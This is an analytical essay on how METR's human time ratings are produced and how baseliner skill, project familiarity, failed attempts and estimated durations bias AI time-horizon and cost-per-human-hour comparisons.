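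The likely direction of the error is less helpful to his case. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, an average engineer would need more time than the ratings indicate. Measured against that engineer, AI labor would be cheaper and the time horizons longer than in METR's figures.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

A pool of people who are all faster than average distorts every rating equally. The distortion is harder to correct when the people who do long tasks are stronger than those who do short ones. This is likely, since evaluators look for people who can complete difficult tasks, and David Rein of METR has said that longer tasks call for more specialized people. Low success rates add to the effect, because often fewer than half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeed, and the people who succeed are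 probably stronger than those who fail.

Suppose a typical contractor completes a short task in 30 minutes, and a specialist who works twice as fast completes a long one in 8 hours. An AI uses 250,000 tokens on the short task and 8 million on the long one. F is then 500,000 tokens per human hour on the short task and 1 million on the long one, so the cost of AI labor appears to double as tasks get longer. But the typical contractor would have needed 16 hours for the long task, which would make F 500,000 on both, so the apparent rise comes entirely from timing a faster person on the long task.

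The strength of this effect in METR's data is unclear. Kwa and colleagues say that baseliners' skills varied significantly and that METR tried to match people with suitable tasks, though probably imperfectly.

METR's note argues that even errors related to task length would have little effect on the growth of time horizons, because the tasks cover a range of roughly 10,000 to 1. A rough calculation supports this. A range of 10,000 contains 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take twice as long as their ratings, the range contains 14.3, and the estimated doubling time falls by only about 7%. But an analyst calculating F for the longest tasks would still be wrong by a factor of two. The note also reports a concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so an error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

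Random variation can make the longest ratings too long. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because the people who did them happened to be slow, so METR thinks that most of its longest tasks are rated too high. This offsets some of the effect of stronger people, who make long ratings too short for a typical contractor, but nobody has shown which effect is larger. An evaluator could find out by having the same people do both short and long tasks, which would show how fast each person works relative to the others.

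### Matching the people to the comparison

Faster people usually cost more per hour, so the hours and the wage in a cost comparison should come from the same kind of worker. Suppose an AI completes a task with 3 million tokens at $10 per million. A contractor on $100 an hour needs 6 hours for the same task, and a leading researcher on $300 an hour needs 2.

| Hours taken from | Wage taken from | Tokens per human hour | AI cost per human hour | Human wage divided by AI cost |
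|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Contractor | 500,000 | $5 | 20 |
| Leading researcher | Leading researcher | 1,500,000 | $15 | 20 |
| Contractor | Leading researcher | 500,000 | $5 | 60 |
| Leading researcher | Contractor | 1,500,000 | $15 | 6.7 |

Either person's work costs $600 and the AI's costs $30, so the correct human-to-AI cost ratio is 20. Combining one person's hours with the other's wage makes the ratio three times too high or too low.

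Kwa and colleagues priced their contractors' time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. At that wage, more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. The wage is near the top of the $75 to $150 an hour, including the completion bonus, that METR paid contractors who completed a task at the average pace. It would overstate the human cost if Google's engineers worked much faster than the contractors.

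METR's ratings are best for estimating the cost of replacing a hired contractor, because contractors did the work and their pay is known. The wage used in the estimate should include their bonuses, since the contractors might have worked more slowly without them.

METR's contractors are a reasonable but uncertain substitute for a typical machine-learning researcher. They are probably more skilled than an average engineer and slower than the best people at an AI company, and a typical researcher may fall anywhere between those two groups. An analyst could calculate F with the published time ratings, then with those times halved and doubled, to see whether the conclusion changes.

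A leading researcher is the hardest to compare with an AI. METR's hours are longer than such a person would need, by an unknown amount. TasteVal's specialists are a better match, but their hours cover only designing experiments and interpreting the results. The choice of whose hours to use also changes the number of researcher-equivalents. With the figures in the table, a company producing 1 billion tokens a day could match 250 contractors working eight-hour days, but only about 83 leading researchers.

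Even that conversion assumes that three contractors can do the work of one leading researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes the standard economic model of research for a similar assumption. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and models the range of tasks an AI can do separately from how efficiently it does them. The same distinction applies to people. If a contractor would never finish a task, their hours can't be converted into a leading researcher's, and the only way to measure H is to time someone who can finish it.

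## How familiarity with a project changes the hours

People who join a research project spend part of their first weeks learning how its code is organized, which tools it uses and what their colleagues have already tried. A low-context worker is skilled but new to the project, while a high-context worker already knows its code, data and history. Even with the same training and wage, the high-context worker can finish some jobs many times faster. The 5-minute and 81-minute repair times come from a small experiment in which METR timed both kinds of worker on the same tasks.

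### METR's experiment with its own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from one of METR's internal code repositories. They split one issue that contained two unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks. METR's staff had to do this work anyway, and METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took. Outside contractors then tried the same issues, and the paper gives their times for four of the six tasks.

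Maintainers graded the contractors' and AI models' solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's code. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it (add it to the shared code) unchanged, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite. Contractors also tried grading, but the correlations between their scores were only 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers.

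| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Slowdown | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting script that crashes | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 64 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues put the slowdown at 5 to 18 times. Four pairs from a single repository are weak evidence for this range, and the contractor on the split issue worked on a slightly different version of the task. The contractor who scored 0.25 hadn't finished the job to the maintainers' standard, so the true slowdown on that task is larger than 5.7. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five, which suggests rounding. If the plotting script recorded as 5 minutes took between 2.5 and 7.5, the slowdown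 on that task was between 11 and 32 times.

The evidence that maintainers are faster is stronger than the evidence for how much faster they are, because ordinary differences between people would rarely produce four gaps this large in the same direction. But none of the four tasks took a maintainer longer than 20 minutes. The longest task in the experiment took a maintainer 235 minutes, and no contractor time is available for comparison.

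### Which hours matched the AI results

Kwa and colleagues gave the six tasks to GPT-4o, o1 and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually five times each. No model completed the commenting task in about 30 attempts, although the maintainers' time of 5 minutes would suggest it was easy. On the other two 5-minute tasks, o1 averaged 0.875 and 0.85. All three models scored zero on the three longer tasks, including two that took maintainers only 20 minutes.

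The success rates were lower than the maintainers' times predict and reasonably consistent with the contractors' times. As a rough check, the table below applies the time-horizon formula to the four tasks that have both times, assuming that each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's main tasks | Predicted success from maintainer times | Predicted success from contractor times | Average score |
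|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

The contractors' times come closer for every model, although the scores include partial credit and so aren't exact success rates. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the labor of a person with little context. This is plausible because an AI agent, like a contractor, starts with a short description and an unfamiliar repository.

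However, the contractors and the models struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, such as DVC, a program for tracking versions of data, or had forgotten statistical techniques. The models could use the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider codebase. A contractor's 93 minutes therefore include some learning time that an AI doesn't need, and the close match on four tasks may be partly luck.

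A later result from METR (2025) at first seems to favor maintainers' hours. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues that maintainers of two large open-source projects had resolved in 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). Its 50% horizon was about an hour, so the same formula predicts a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task. If contractors would have needed five times as long, the formula would predict 17% from their hours.

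METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that the projects could merge unchanged. Each had at least three kinds of fault, such as too few tests, incomplete documentation or incorrect formatting. Even the solutions that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair, a third of the average time the maintainers had spent on the original work.

Fifteen failures in a row would happen about once in 6,000 tries if the true success rate were 44%, and about once in 16 if it were 17%. As in the experiment on METR's own code, contractors' hours seem to predict AI success better when people review the whole solution, although nobody timed contractors on these 18 issues. METR notes that both projects have very high standards for documentation and testing. Research code that only its author will use has to meet fewer such standards, so maintainers' hours may predict AI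 success better there.

### What familiar workers know

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees rely on for a task but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In their example, a software maintainer fixing a bug guesses the cause from earlier bugs in the same program and finds the right place quickly because they know the code. The maintainer also knows from the organization's priorities whether to make a quick patch or a thorough repair.

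The request for the reweighting task is a title and one sentence stating that the procedure doesn't currently reweight runs. A maintainer would know which weights it means and why they matter, but a contractor has to work this out from the code and can easily solve a slightly different problem from the one the maintainers intended.

Knowledge of earlier failures probably matters more in research than in software repair. A newcomer to the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, would probably retry some of the failed ideas that took up most of the contributors' time. This knowledge is also hard to get from documents, because people often don't write up failed experiments.

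Knowledge of tools carries over to other projects, whereas knowledge of one repository's past faults is of little use elsewhere. Someone who learns DVC for one job already knows it at the next.

### Spreading the learning over several tasks

A maintainer's 5 minutes leave out the time they once spent getting to know the code. A simple formula adds a share of it to each task:

h = h₀ + K/n

Here h₀ is the time a task takes once the person is familiar with the project, K is the time spent learning the project, and n is the number of tasks that benefit from that learning. A contractor hired for one job has an n of 1, so all of K counts toward that job's hours.

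The four pairs in METR's experiment fit this formula better than a constant multiplier. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, with an average of 80, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. If the contractors were 16 times slower, the 20-minute task would have taken them more than five hours, but it took 113 minutes. With K at 80 minutes and h₀ at 5, the first task takes 85 minutes, but the average over 16 such tasks is 10 minutes.

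On a larger project, suppose learning takes 40 hours and each task takes a familiar worker 2 hours.

| Tasks that share the learning | Hours per task | Multiple of a familiar worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In this example, the hours for an equally able freelancer and long-serving employee could differ by a factor of 17. The number of tasks, n, is rarely obvious, because people leave and their knowledge goes out of date when colleagues rewrite the code. The formula also assumes that all the learning is useful later. An hour spent understanding a file that nobody will touch again should count entirely toward the current task.

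K has to exclude the time spent acquiring the general background a task requires. In the AXRP interview with METR's David Rein, the host Daniel Filan compares multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple type of differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for someone who knows how, but the equation requires much more prior study. Rein replies that METR tries to leave out differences in expertise and measure how long a task takes someone who already has the necessary background. This is also reasonable for costs, because wages already reflect general education. Learning a particular project is different because the employer pays for that time again with every new hire.

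### Whether the gap shrinks on longer tasks

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the 5–18 times slowdown to METR's main results. It estimates that a task that took METR's contractors 50 minutes might take someone familiar with the code 3 to 10 minutes. A reader objected that the large multiplier comes from applying months of accumulated knowledge to a very short task. If a familiar worker needs a month for a project, the reader argued, a newcomer would typically need two months rather than 5 to 18, though perhaps six in a particularly difficult field.

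In the formula, the reader's figures correspond to one to five months of learning for a one-month task. K therefore grows with the size of the job, but more slowly than the job does. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because only a limited amount of learning is useful for a 10-minute repair.

The essay's author agreed that the gap should narrow, but thought METR's present horizons needed a substantial discount. He also suspected that a task that takes a newcomer twice as long as another might take a familiar worker more than twice as long. Under the formula, if learning takes 80 minutes, tasks that take a newcomer 90 and 180 minutes take a familiar worker 10 and 100, so the second task takes the familiar worker ten times as long.

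METR's main tasks, unlike the repairs in its own code, need little background, so dividing its published time ratings by 5 or 18 would still be a mistake. People in the recordings spent about a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Even without that time, a two-hour task would take about an hour and a half.

### Albanie's argument about acquiring context

In a comment on the time-horizon paper, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie uses tenfold as a rough figure for the benefit of knowing a codebase well. He attributes most of it to things the maintainers already knew and the contractors had to learn during the task. He adds that METR's hiring process also selects people who are good at this kind of work, which would make the benefit from familiarity alone less than tenfold.

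Albanie argues that AI models take in information far faster than people do, but their users don't give them most of what an employee sees in the first months on a project. His examples are chat threads, emails, future plans, records of conversations and the history of commands typed on the same server. He calls this unused information a "context overhang". Companies don't share it partly because the records are in formats meant for people and partly because sharing them creates security risks, but he expects the economic benefit to overcome both obstacles.

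Albanie expects that once agents have this material, they will gain at least most of the advantage people get from learning a project, and possibly a larger one, because no employee can read 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. Many long and valuable tasks depend heavily on context, so he predicted that time horizons would soon rise well above METR's trend. He expected the rise to be sharp at first, then smoother as extra documents added less.

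Horizons did rise faster after the paper appeared. METR (2026) reported roughly a sixfold increase in nine months, whereas doubling every seven months, as before, would have produced about a 2.5-fold increase. This doesn't confirm Albanie's explanation, because METR's tasks were still self-contained and access to a company's emails and plans could not have helped.

His claim that models would make good use of the extra information is the most doubtful step. In METR's test on open-source projects, all the developers' discussions were public and the code was well documented, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed to meet the projects' standards. METR used a simple agent and suggested that project-specific instructions with good examples might have helped. The model also dates from early 2025, and newer models may use such material much better.

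If Albanie is right, the cost advantage could be large. If an AI reads 300,000 tokens of project records for every task, at $10 per million tokens, the reading costs $3 per task. A person who earns $60 an hour and needs 40 hours to learn the project costs $2,400 before the first task, and would have to complete 800 tasks to bring that down to $3 per task. This calculation assumes that the AI learns as much from reading the records as the person learns in those 40 hours, which nobody has shown.

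### Which worker to compare with an AI

The case for low-context hours is that an AI agent usually starts with no experience of the project and has to read the code during the task. A fair comparison therefore includes the time a person spends reading the code, as well as the instructions. The limited evidence on success rates also favors low-context hours.

METR also interprets its ratings as the hours a new hire or freelancer would need. It warns that they probably overestimate how long experts take, because professionals usually know much more about their everyday work than the people METR timed knew about their tasks. For the same reason, an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes an experienced employee eight hours.

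The case for high-context hours starts with what an employer would otherwise pay for. If a maintainer is available, the alternative to an AI repair is 5 minutes of the maintainer's time, and the maintainer's past learning costs the same whoever does the job. Rein says in the AXRP interview that METR wants to time the people one would naturally expect to do a task in the real world. He was talking about expertise, but the same principle suggests timing the maintainer when the fault is in METR's own code. An AI also has broader knowledge of tools than any newcomer, and its users can give it the project's documents.

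The success rates don't settle this disagreement, because they concern which tasks an AI can do, and a cost comparison concerns what the work would otherwise cost. Low-context hours seem the better guide to whether an AI will succeed. For costs, the right hours depend on the employer's situation, and the tokens-per-hour factor changes by the same multiple as the hours:

- An employer with an experienced maintainer who has time for the job should use h₀.
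- An employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer for a single job should use h₀ + K.
- A company deciding how to staff a new project should use h₀ + K/n, with a realistic estimate of how many tasks each person will complete.

Most research labor is closest to the last case, since researchers usually stay on a project for months or years. Their average hours therefore lie between the maintainer's and the contractor's, probably closer to the maintainer's when the tasks are short and similar. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, also assume intermediate familiarity, that of an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code.

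### Familiarity in other kinds of research

METR's experiment covers small repairs to one organization's software. For a broader figure, Kwa and colleagues cite an article on hiring practice that gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year for new employees to settle in. They add that employees often start to be productive partway through. The range isn't specific to scientists.

It also measures calendar time, which an analyst has to convert into hours of learning. Suppose a new scientist takes six months to settle in and is half as productive as an experienced colleague during that time. At 167 working hours a month, K is about 500 hours. If the scientist stays for three years, or about 6,000 hours, K adds about five and a half minutes of learning to each hour of experienced-level work. If they leave after one year, it adds 20 minutes.

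Laboratory work may depend on familiarity in ways that software work doesn't. A biologist may know from experience that one incubator runs warm or that a certain cell line grows badly after being thawed twice. If nobody has written this down, giving an AI the project's documents won't help, and a visiting scientist would have to learn it from a failed experiment. But some laboratories follow standard procedures so closely that a trained newcomer could work at nearly full speed within days. We can't tell from repairs to METR's code which pattern is more common.

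Part of knowing a project is knowing which colleague can answer a question. METR points out that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, whereas its own tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with another person.

Albanie would like a detailed study comparing the time people spend learning a project with the time they then spend on its tasks. A research group could give several newcomers a series of similar-sized tasks on one project and time each person on every task. The drop in their times from the first task to the last would give an estimate of K, and experienced members' times on the same tasks would give h₀. Using the same people throughout would also separate familiarity from skill, which METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors could not do.

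## Turning several attempts into one time rating

An evaluator has to give a task a single time rating even when three people finish it in different times and two others give up. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues used this rule in 2025, and METR still uses it for its larger set of tasks.

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Someone is therefore about as likely to need twice the typical time as half of it. METR checked this in March 2026 on tasks that several people had completed. The times fitted a log-normal distribution reasonably well, and they varied between people by about the same factor on every task.

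When completion times are log-normal, their geometric mean estimates the median, the time that half of people exceed. An employer's expected cost depends on the arithmetic mean, which is about 36% higher given the between-person spread that METR estimated. An analyst estimating that cost would therefore need to raise a geometric-mean rating by about a third. METR's own figure for the difference, 25%, is probably lower because the two means are equal for any task that only one person completed.

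### Why METR leaves out failed attempts

METR kept 286 successful baselines from roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, or 62%, though it dropped some of the others for breaking its rules rather than for failing. The main text of the 2025 paper divides the same 286 by 558 attempts, or 51%, because its total also includes RE-Bench.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring failures. First, to use them properly, METR would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, and a handful of attempts per task is too few to estimate that. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored, and METR's pay terms encouraged contractors to drop hard tasks for easier ones.

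The principled reason for ignoring failed attempts makes sense for METR's purpose, which is to predict how hard a task is for an AI. A contractor who gets bored after two hours hasn't shown that the task is difficult. But ignoring these attempts makes the rating too short, even if none of the failures had anything to do with difficulty. Suppose half of all people need 2 hours for a task and half need 8, and each hour one in ten of those still working gives up because of an interruption. About 81% of the fast people finish, but only 43% of the slow ones, because they have more time to be interrupted. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.2 hours, but it would have been 4 hours if everyone had finished.

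Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes ratings too short and so understates what AI models can do. They expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where people's success rate is often below 50%, and have less confidence in those ratings. The bias also matters more when people fail for reasons that would stop an AI too, for example because the task requires a lucky guess.

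### What abandoned attempts add

Suppose three people complete a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two others each give up after 8. METR's rule gives the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9, which is 6.0 hours. This leaves out the two unfinished attempts, which are censored, meaning they show only that each person needed more than 8 hours.

A simple way to include the two unfinished attempts is to assume a constant success rate, meaning that a person has the same chance of finishing in each hour however long they have already worked. The five people worked 35 hours in total and three of them finished, which is one success for every 35/3, or about 11.7, hours of work. Under this assumption, 11.7 hours is also the estimated average time a person would need to finish.

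That is an ordinary average, so we should compare it with the ordinary average of the three successes, 6.3 hours. Including the two abandoned attempts nearly doubles the average. To compare with METR's 6.0 hours, we can instead assume that times are log-normal with the spread METR estimated. The best-fitting geometric mean is then 8.8 hours, 46% above the rating based on successes alone.

The 11.7 hours are also the working time an employer would have paid for per finished task, whatever one assumes about success rates. An employer who paid all five people would have paid for 35 hours and received three finished tasks. This is the natural value of H when the employer would have to pay for failures as well.

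How much the abandoned attempts add depends on how long they lasted. The table compares the example with one where the same two people give up after only an hour.

| Method | Two people give up after 8 hours | Two people give up after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 6.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Geometric mean of successes divided by success rate | 10.0 hours | 10.0 hours |
| Geometric mean with censored attempts, log-normal times | 8.8 hours | 6.1 hours |
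| Total hours divided by successes | 11.7 hours | 7.0 hours |

Someone who quits after an hour reveals little about a task that usually takes six hours, and the last two methods account for this. The method in the second row uses only the number of failures, so it treats an early quit like any other failure.

For a cost comparison, the right choice depends on whether the same failures would happen in an ordinary job. If a researcher works honestly for eight hours and gets nowhere, those hours are a normal research expense and belong in H. A contractor who leaves after ten minutes because another task pays better would probably have continued on a salary. The failed attempts in METR's data include both kinds, so for the task in the example, 6.0 hours is probably too low and 11.7 may be too high.

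### How survival analysis works and when it misleads

Survival analysis methods combine completed and censored times. Medical researchers use them to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. A patient who leaves the study after three years counts as having lived for at least three. In its January 2026 note, METR says treating failed baselines this way would lengthen its ratings, but it doesn't estimate by how much. In March, METR listed accounting for failures among several reasonable changes that were too much work to include in that analysis.

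The method assumes that people who stop would have needed about as much more time as those who carry on. Whether this is true depends on why they stop:

- A lost internet connection has nothing to do with the person's progress, so the assumption holds. The hours worked before it count as usual.
- Someone who realizes that they are stuck probably needed much longer than those who kept going, so the method makes the rating too short. This was probably common at METR, which encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time.
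- Someone without the right expertise might never have finished. Including their hours makes the rating too long for a qualified person.
- A bored person may stop trying long before they stop the clock. The recording then contains hours without real effort, which also makes the rating too long.

Quitting for reasons unrelated to difficulty therefore doesn't distort the time rating if the person was working until they stopped. It causes more error when an analyst divides by the success rate, because every interruption then makes the task look harder.

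Survival analysis can also mislead when everyone stops at the same time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR in effect cut most people off at eight hours. It gives the example of two tasks, one that takes 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every duration in each range equally likely. If people can succeed only within eight hours, the successful times look the same for both tasks, and METR's rule would rate both at about 4 hours, even though they take 5.5 and 50.5 hours on average.

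The failure rates distinguish the two tasks, because about 78% of people would finish the first in time and only 7% would finish the second. Dividing total hours by successes gives about 6.8 hours for the first task and 110 for the second. The second figure is more than twice the true average because the method assumes the chance of finishing in any given hour is constant, but on this task it rises over time. Nobody worked beyond eight hours, so we can't detect this error from the recorded times. Survival analysis can show that a task takes much longer than eight hours, but estimating how much longer requires longer attempts.

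Random variation pushes the longest ratings up, because some of those tasks happened to have slow baseliners. When METR capped all ratings at eight hours to gauge this effect, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. Leaving out failures pushes ratings down, but METR hasn't measured by how much, so we don't know how far the two errors cancel out.

### Pass marks and success rates

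METR leaves failed attempts out of its time ratings. In HCAST, an attempt by a person or an AI model fails if it misses the task's target score. The CUDA task, for example, requires making a program 30 times faster. A contractor who makes it 28 times faster in eight hours may have done useful work, but the attempt fails and the eight hours don't count toward the rating. A higher target could shorten the rating by turning more of the slow successes into failures.

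RE-Bench avoids this problem by fixing its rating at eight hours. A poor full-length attempt counts because it lowers the average score that serves as the pass mark, but the calculation still excludes anyone who gives up after three hours.

The average score is also a demanding pass mark. If scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of the people who set the mark fall below it. An employer who needed a result at least that good would pay for two eight-hour attempts on average, so a pass takes closer to 16 hours of human work than 8. The mark was also hard for AI models to reach in 2025. In Kwa and colleagues' results, o1 passed in 7% of its RE-Bench runs and the newer o3 in 40%.

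Kwa and colleagues also tried giving AI models partial credit for scores below the success threshold. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They consider the higher figure an overstatement, because getting an average score of 50% on a task is usually easier than matching a person in half of the attempts.

In July 2025, METR used a simple correction for human failures when it estimated time horizons in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* divides the typical time of successful people by the share who succeed:

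adjusted time = geometric mean of successful times ÷ human success rate

In OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, so METR multiplied every human time by 1/0.7236, or about 1.38. This gives the hours an employer pays for per success if failed attempts take as long as successful ones, but it overestimates them if failed attempts are usually shorter.

The correction has a much larger effect when success rates differ between tasks. For a mock version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour contest with 15 questions, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It also assumed that a strong student solves the first question 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. After the correction, the longest question counts as 49 times as long as the shortest, although the time spent on it has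 not changed.

METR did not apply the correction to its own software and research tasks, again because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI models. This is consistent with its reasoning, but METR's published hours for software tasks and for computer use therefore follow different rules. An analyst comparing tokens per human hour across the two fields would first have to correct both or neither.

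### The baseliners' own time horizon

If failures are also counted, METR's baseliners have a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because of the pay terms. The time ratings probably lower the figure further. A task that takes 50 hours but is rated at 4, as in the contributor's example, adds many failures to the results for four-hour tasks, which makes the baseliners look less reliable at that length than they are.

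If the 1.5 hours were correct, AI models would already have passed the people METR timed. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this comparison between AI models and people deserves more attention. METR measures AI models against a fixed 50% success rate at every task length, although its human baseliners fell well below that on long tasks. The essay uses METR's fitted curve to put the baseliners' 50% horizon at 98 minutes and their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. The same curve gives them a success rate of about 78% on ten-minute tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks.

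The essay proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks up to about 4.5 hours long. By this measure, AI horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The new measure still uses METR's ratings, so it doesn't correct the bias from leaving out failures.

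The essay accepts that METR's contractors had weak incentives. To test how much this matters, it assumes that properly motivated people would succeed on 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks, then projects when AI models would become more reliable than people at every task length.

| Assumed human success on 16-hour tasks | Projected date for AI models to pass people at every length | Human hours per completed task |
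|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | September 2026 | 73 |
| 50% | December 2026 | 32 |
| 80% | April 2027 | 20 |

The last column, which isn't from the essay, shows the hours an employer would pay for if every attempt took 16 hours. The projected dates differ by less than eight months, but the hours differ by a factor of 3.6. How often a salaried researcher would fail therefore matters for cost comparisons, but METR's data can't show this.

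The new measure is even more sensitive for individual models. With METR's actual baselines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stayed ahead of people on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes. Assuming instead that people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks lowers the figure to 35.9 minutes. According to the essay, the larger number shouldn't be taken literally, because the success curves for Opus 4.5 and the baseliners fall at almost the same rate as tasks get longer, so a tiny error in either slope greatly shifts the point where they cross.

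A reader of the essay suspected that the result came partly from Opus 4.5 doing surprisingly badly on shorter tasks. The author agreed that the model was slightly less reliable on those tasks than GPT-5 models. A model that fails some easy tasks has a flatter fitted curve, which makes it look better on very long ones. METR found a similar effect with the later Opus 4.6. When METR counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

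The essay makes a good case that a fixed 50% success rate isn't the same as human performance. Its argument that METR's baselines can measure human performance is less convincing, because the essay's conclusions about particular models depend on failures that often had little to do with ability.

### The HCAST contributor and METR's replies

Because failures are left out, METR has no successful time to average when nobody completes a task and has to estimate the duration instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is much more critical of these estimates than of the timed ratings. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under METR's conditions, so its rating came mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor insists that both were honest but objects to the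 incentive. In METR's data, the easy version of the task is rated at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

The contributor then repeated METR's analysis using only the tasks that people had completed under METR's conditions, and was surprised that the trend in time horizons hardly changed. Either METR had corrected its estimates well, or the estimated tasks were so hard that AI models failed them whatever their time rating. The contributor warned that these errors might matter more for the next year's models. AI agents could complete nearly all of METR's tasks by February 2026, so the second explanation is no longer very reassuring.

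Another part of the reanalysis kept only HCAST tasks that had never been public, in case AI models had seen the others in training. This first moved the predicted date for AI models to do month-long tasks later, to mid-2039. One of the paper's authors replied that the filter had removed all the tasks under a minute, along with the only results for models from before 2023. Another author calculated that using only 32 of the 170 tasks and two years of models made the uncertainty in the trend about 6.9 times as large. The contributor restored the short tasks, corrected the length of a month from 730 clock hours to 167 working hours, and moved the date to mid-2030.

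Those who replied didn't dispute that ratings based only on successes are too short. One author said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and wished it had baselines for every task. Another said METR was most sure that time horizons were growing exponentially, less sure how fast they were doubling, and less sure still of the exact horizons. A cost comparison depends on the actual number of hours, which is the kind of figure METR was less sure of.

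The contributor also thinks the two kinds of rating err in opposite directions, with timed tasks rated too short and estimated tasks, which are usually harder, rated too long. This would distort the tokens-per-hour factor even if the errors canceled out on average. Suppose an AI uses 500,000 tokens per human hour on every task. If timed tasks are rated at two thirds of their true length and estimated tasks at one and a half times theirs, the factor would be 750,000 for timed tasks and about 333,000 for estimated ones. AI labor would then appear much cheaper on harder tasks, although its true cost per human hour was the same for every task.

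## Hours that nobody timed: self-reports, expert estimates and model estimates

Kwa and colleagues used estimated durations for 21 of their 169 tasks, or about one in five if the very short SWAA questions are excluded. Estimates are much more common for long tasks. In METR's January 2026 set, 26 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have estimated durations.

Those long tasks now largely determine the results for new AI models, which complete nearly all the shorter ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times, which is one of her reasons for not taking Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. She counts 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Anyone can check those solutions, but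 whether each replaced 10 or 30 hours of human work is mostly a matter of judgment.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and this range treats every time rating as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis treating the human times, including the estimated ones, as uncertain. The confidence intervals widened by only 14%. Applied on a logarithmic scale, that would stretch the Opus 4.6 interval to roughly 4.4 to 79 hours. A systematic error as large as the between-person spread had a much larger effect, changing horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

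ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR capped its ratings at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%. The two analyses use different methods, but together they suggest that leaving out failures shortens METR's ratings more than slow baseliners lengthen them.

### Estimating tasks that take weeks

METR also relied on estimates for the much longer tasks it added in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues discuss "difficulty estimation" alongside baselining in an appendix to that update. Newsroom America nevertheless describes each task's difficulty as the time human testers took to finish it. That is true of most of METR's older tasks, but a reader could easily conclude that METR had also timed people on the longest tasks.

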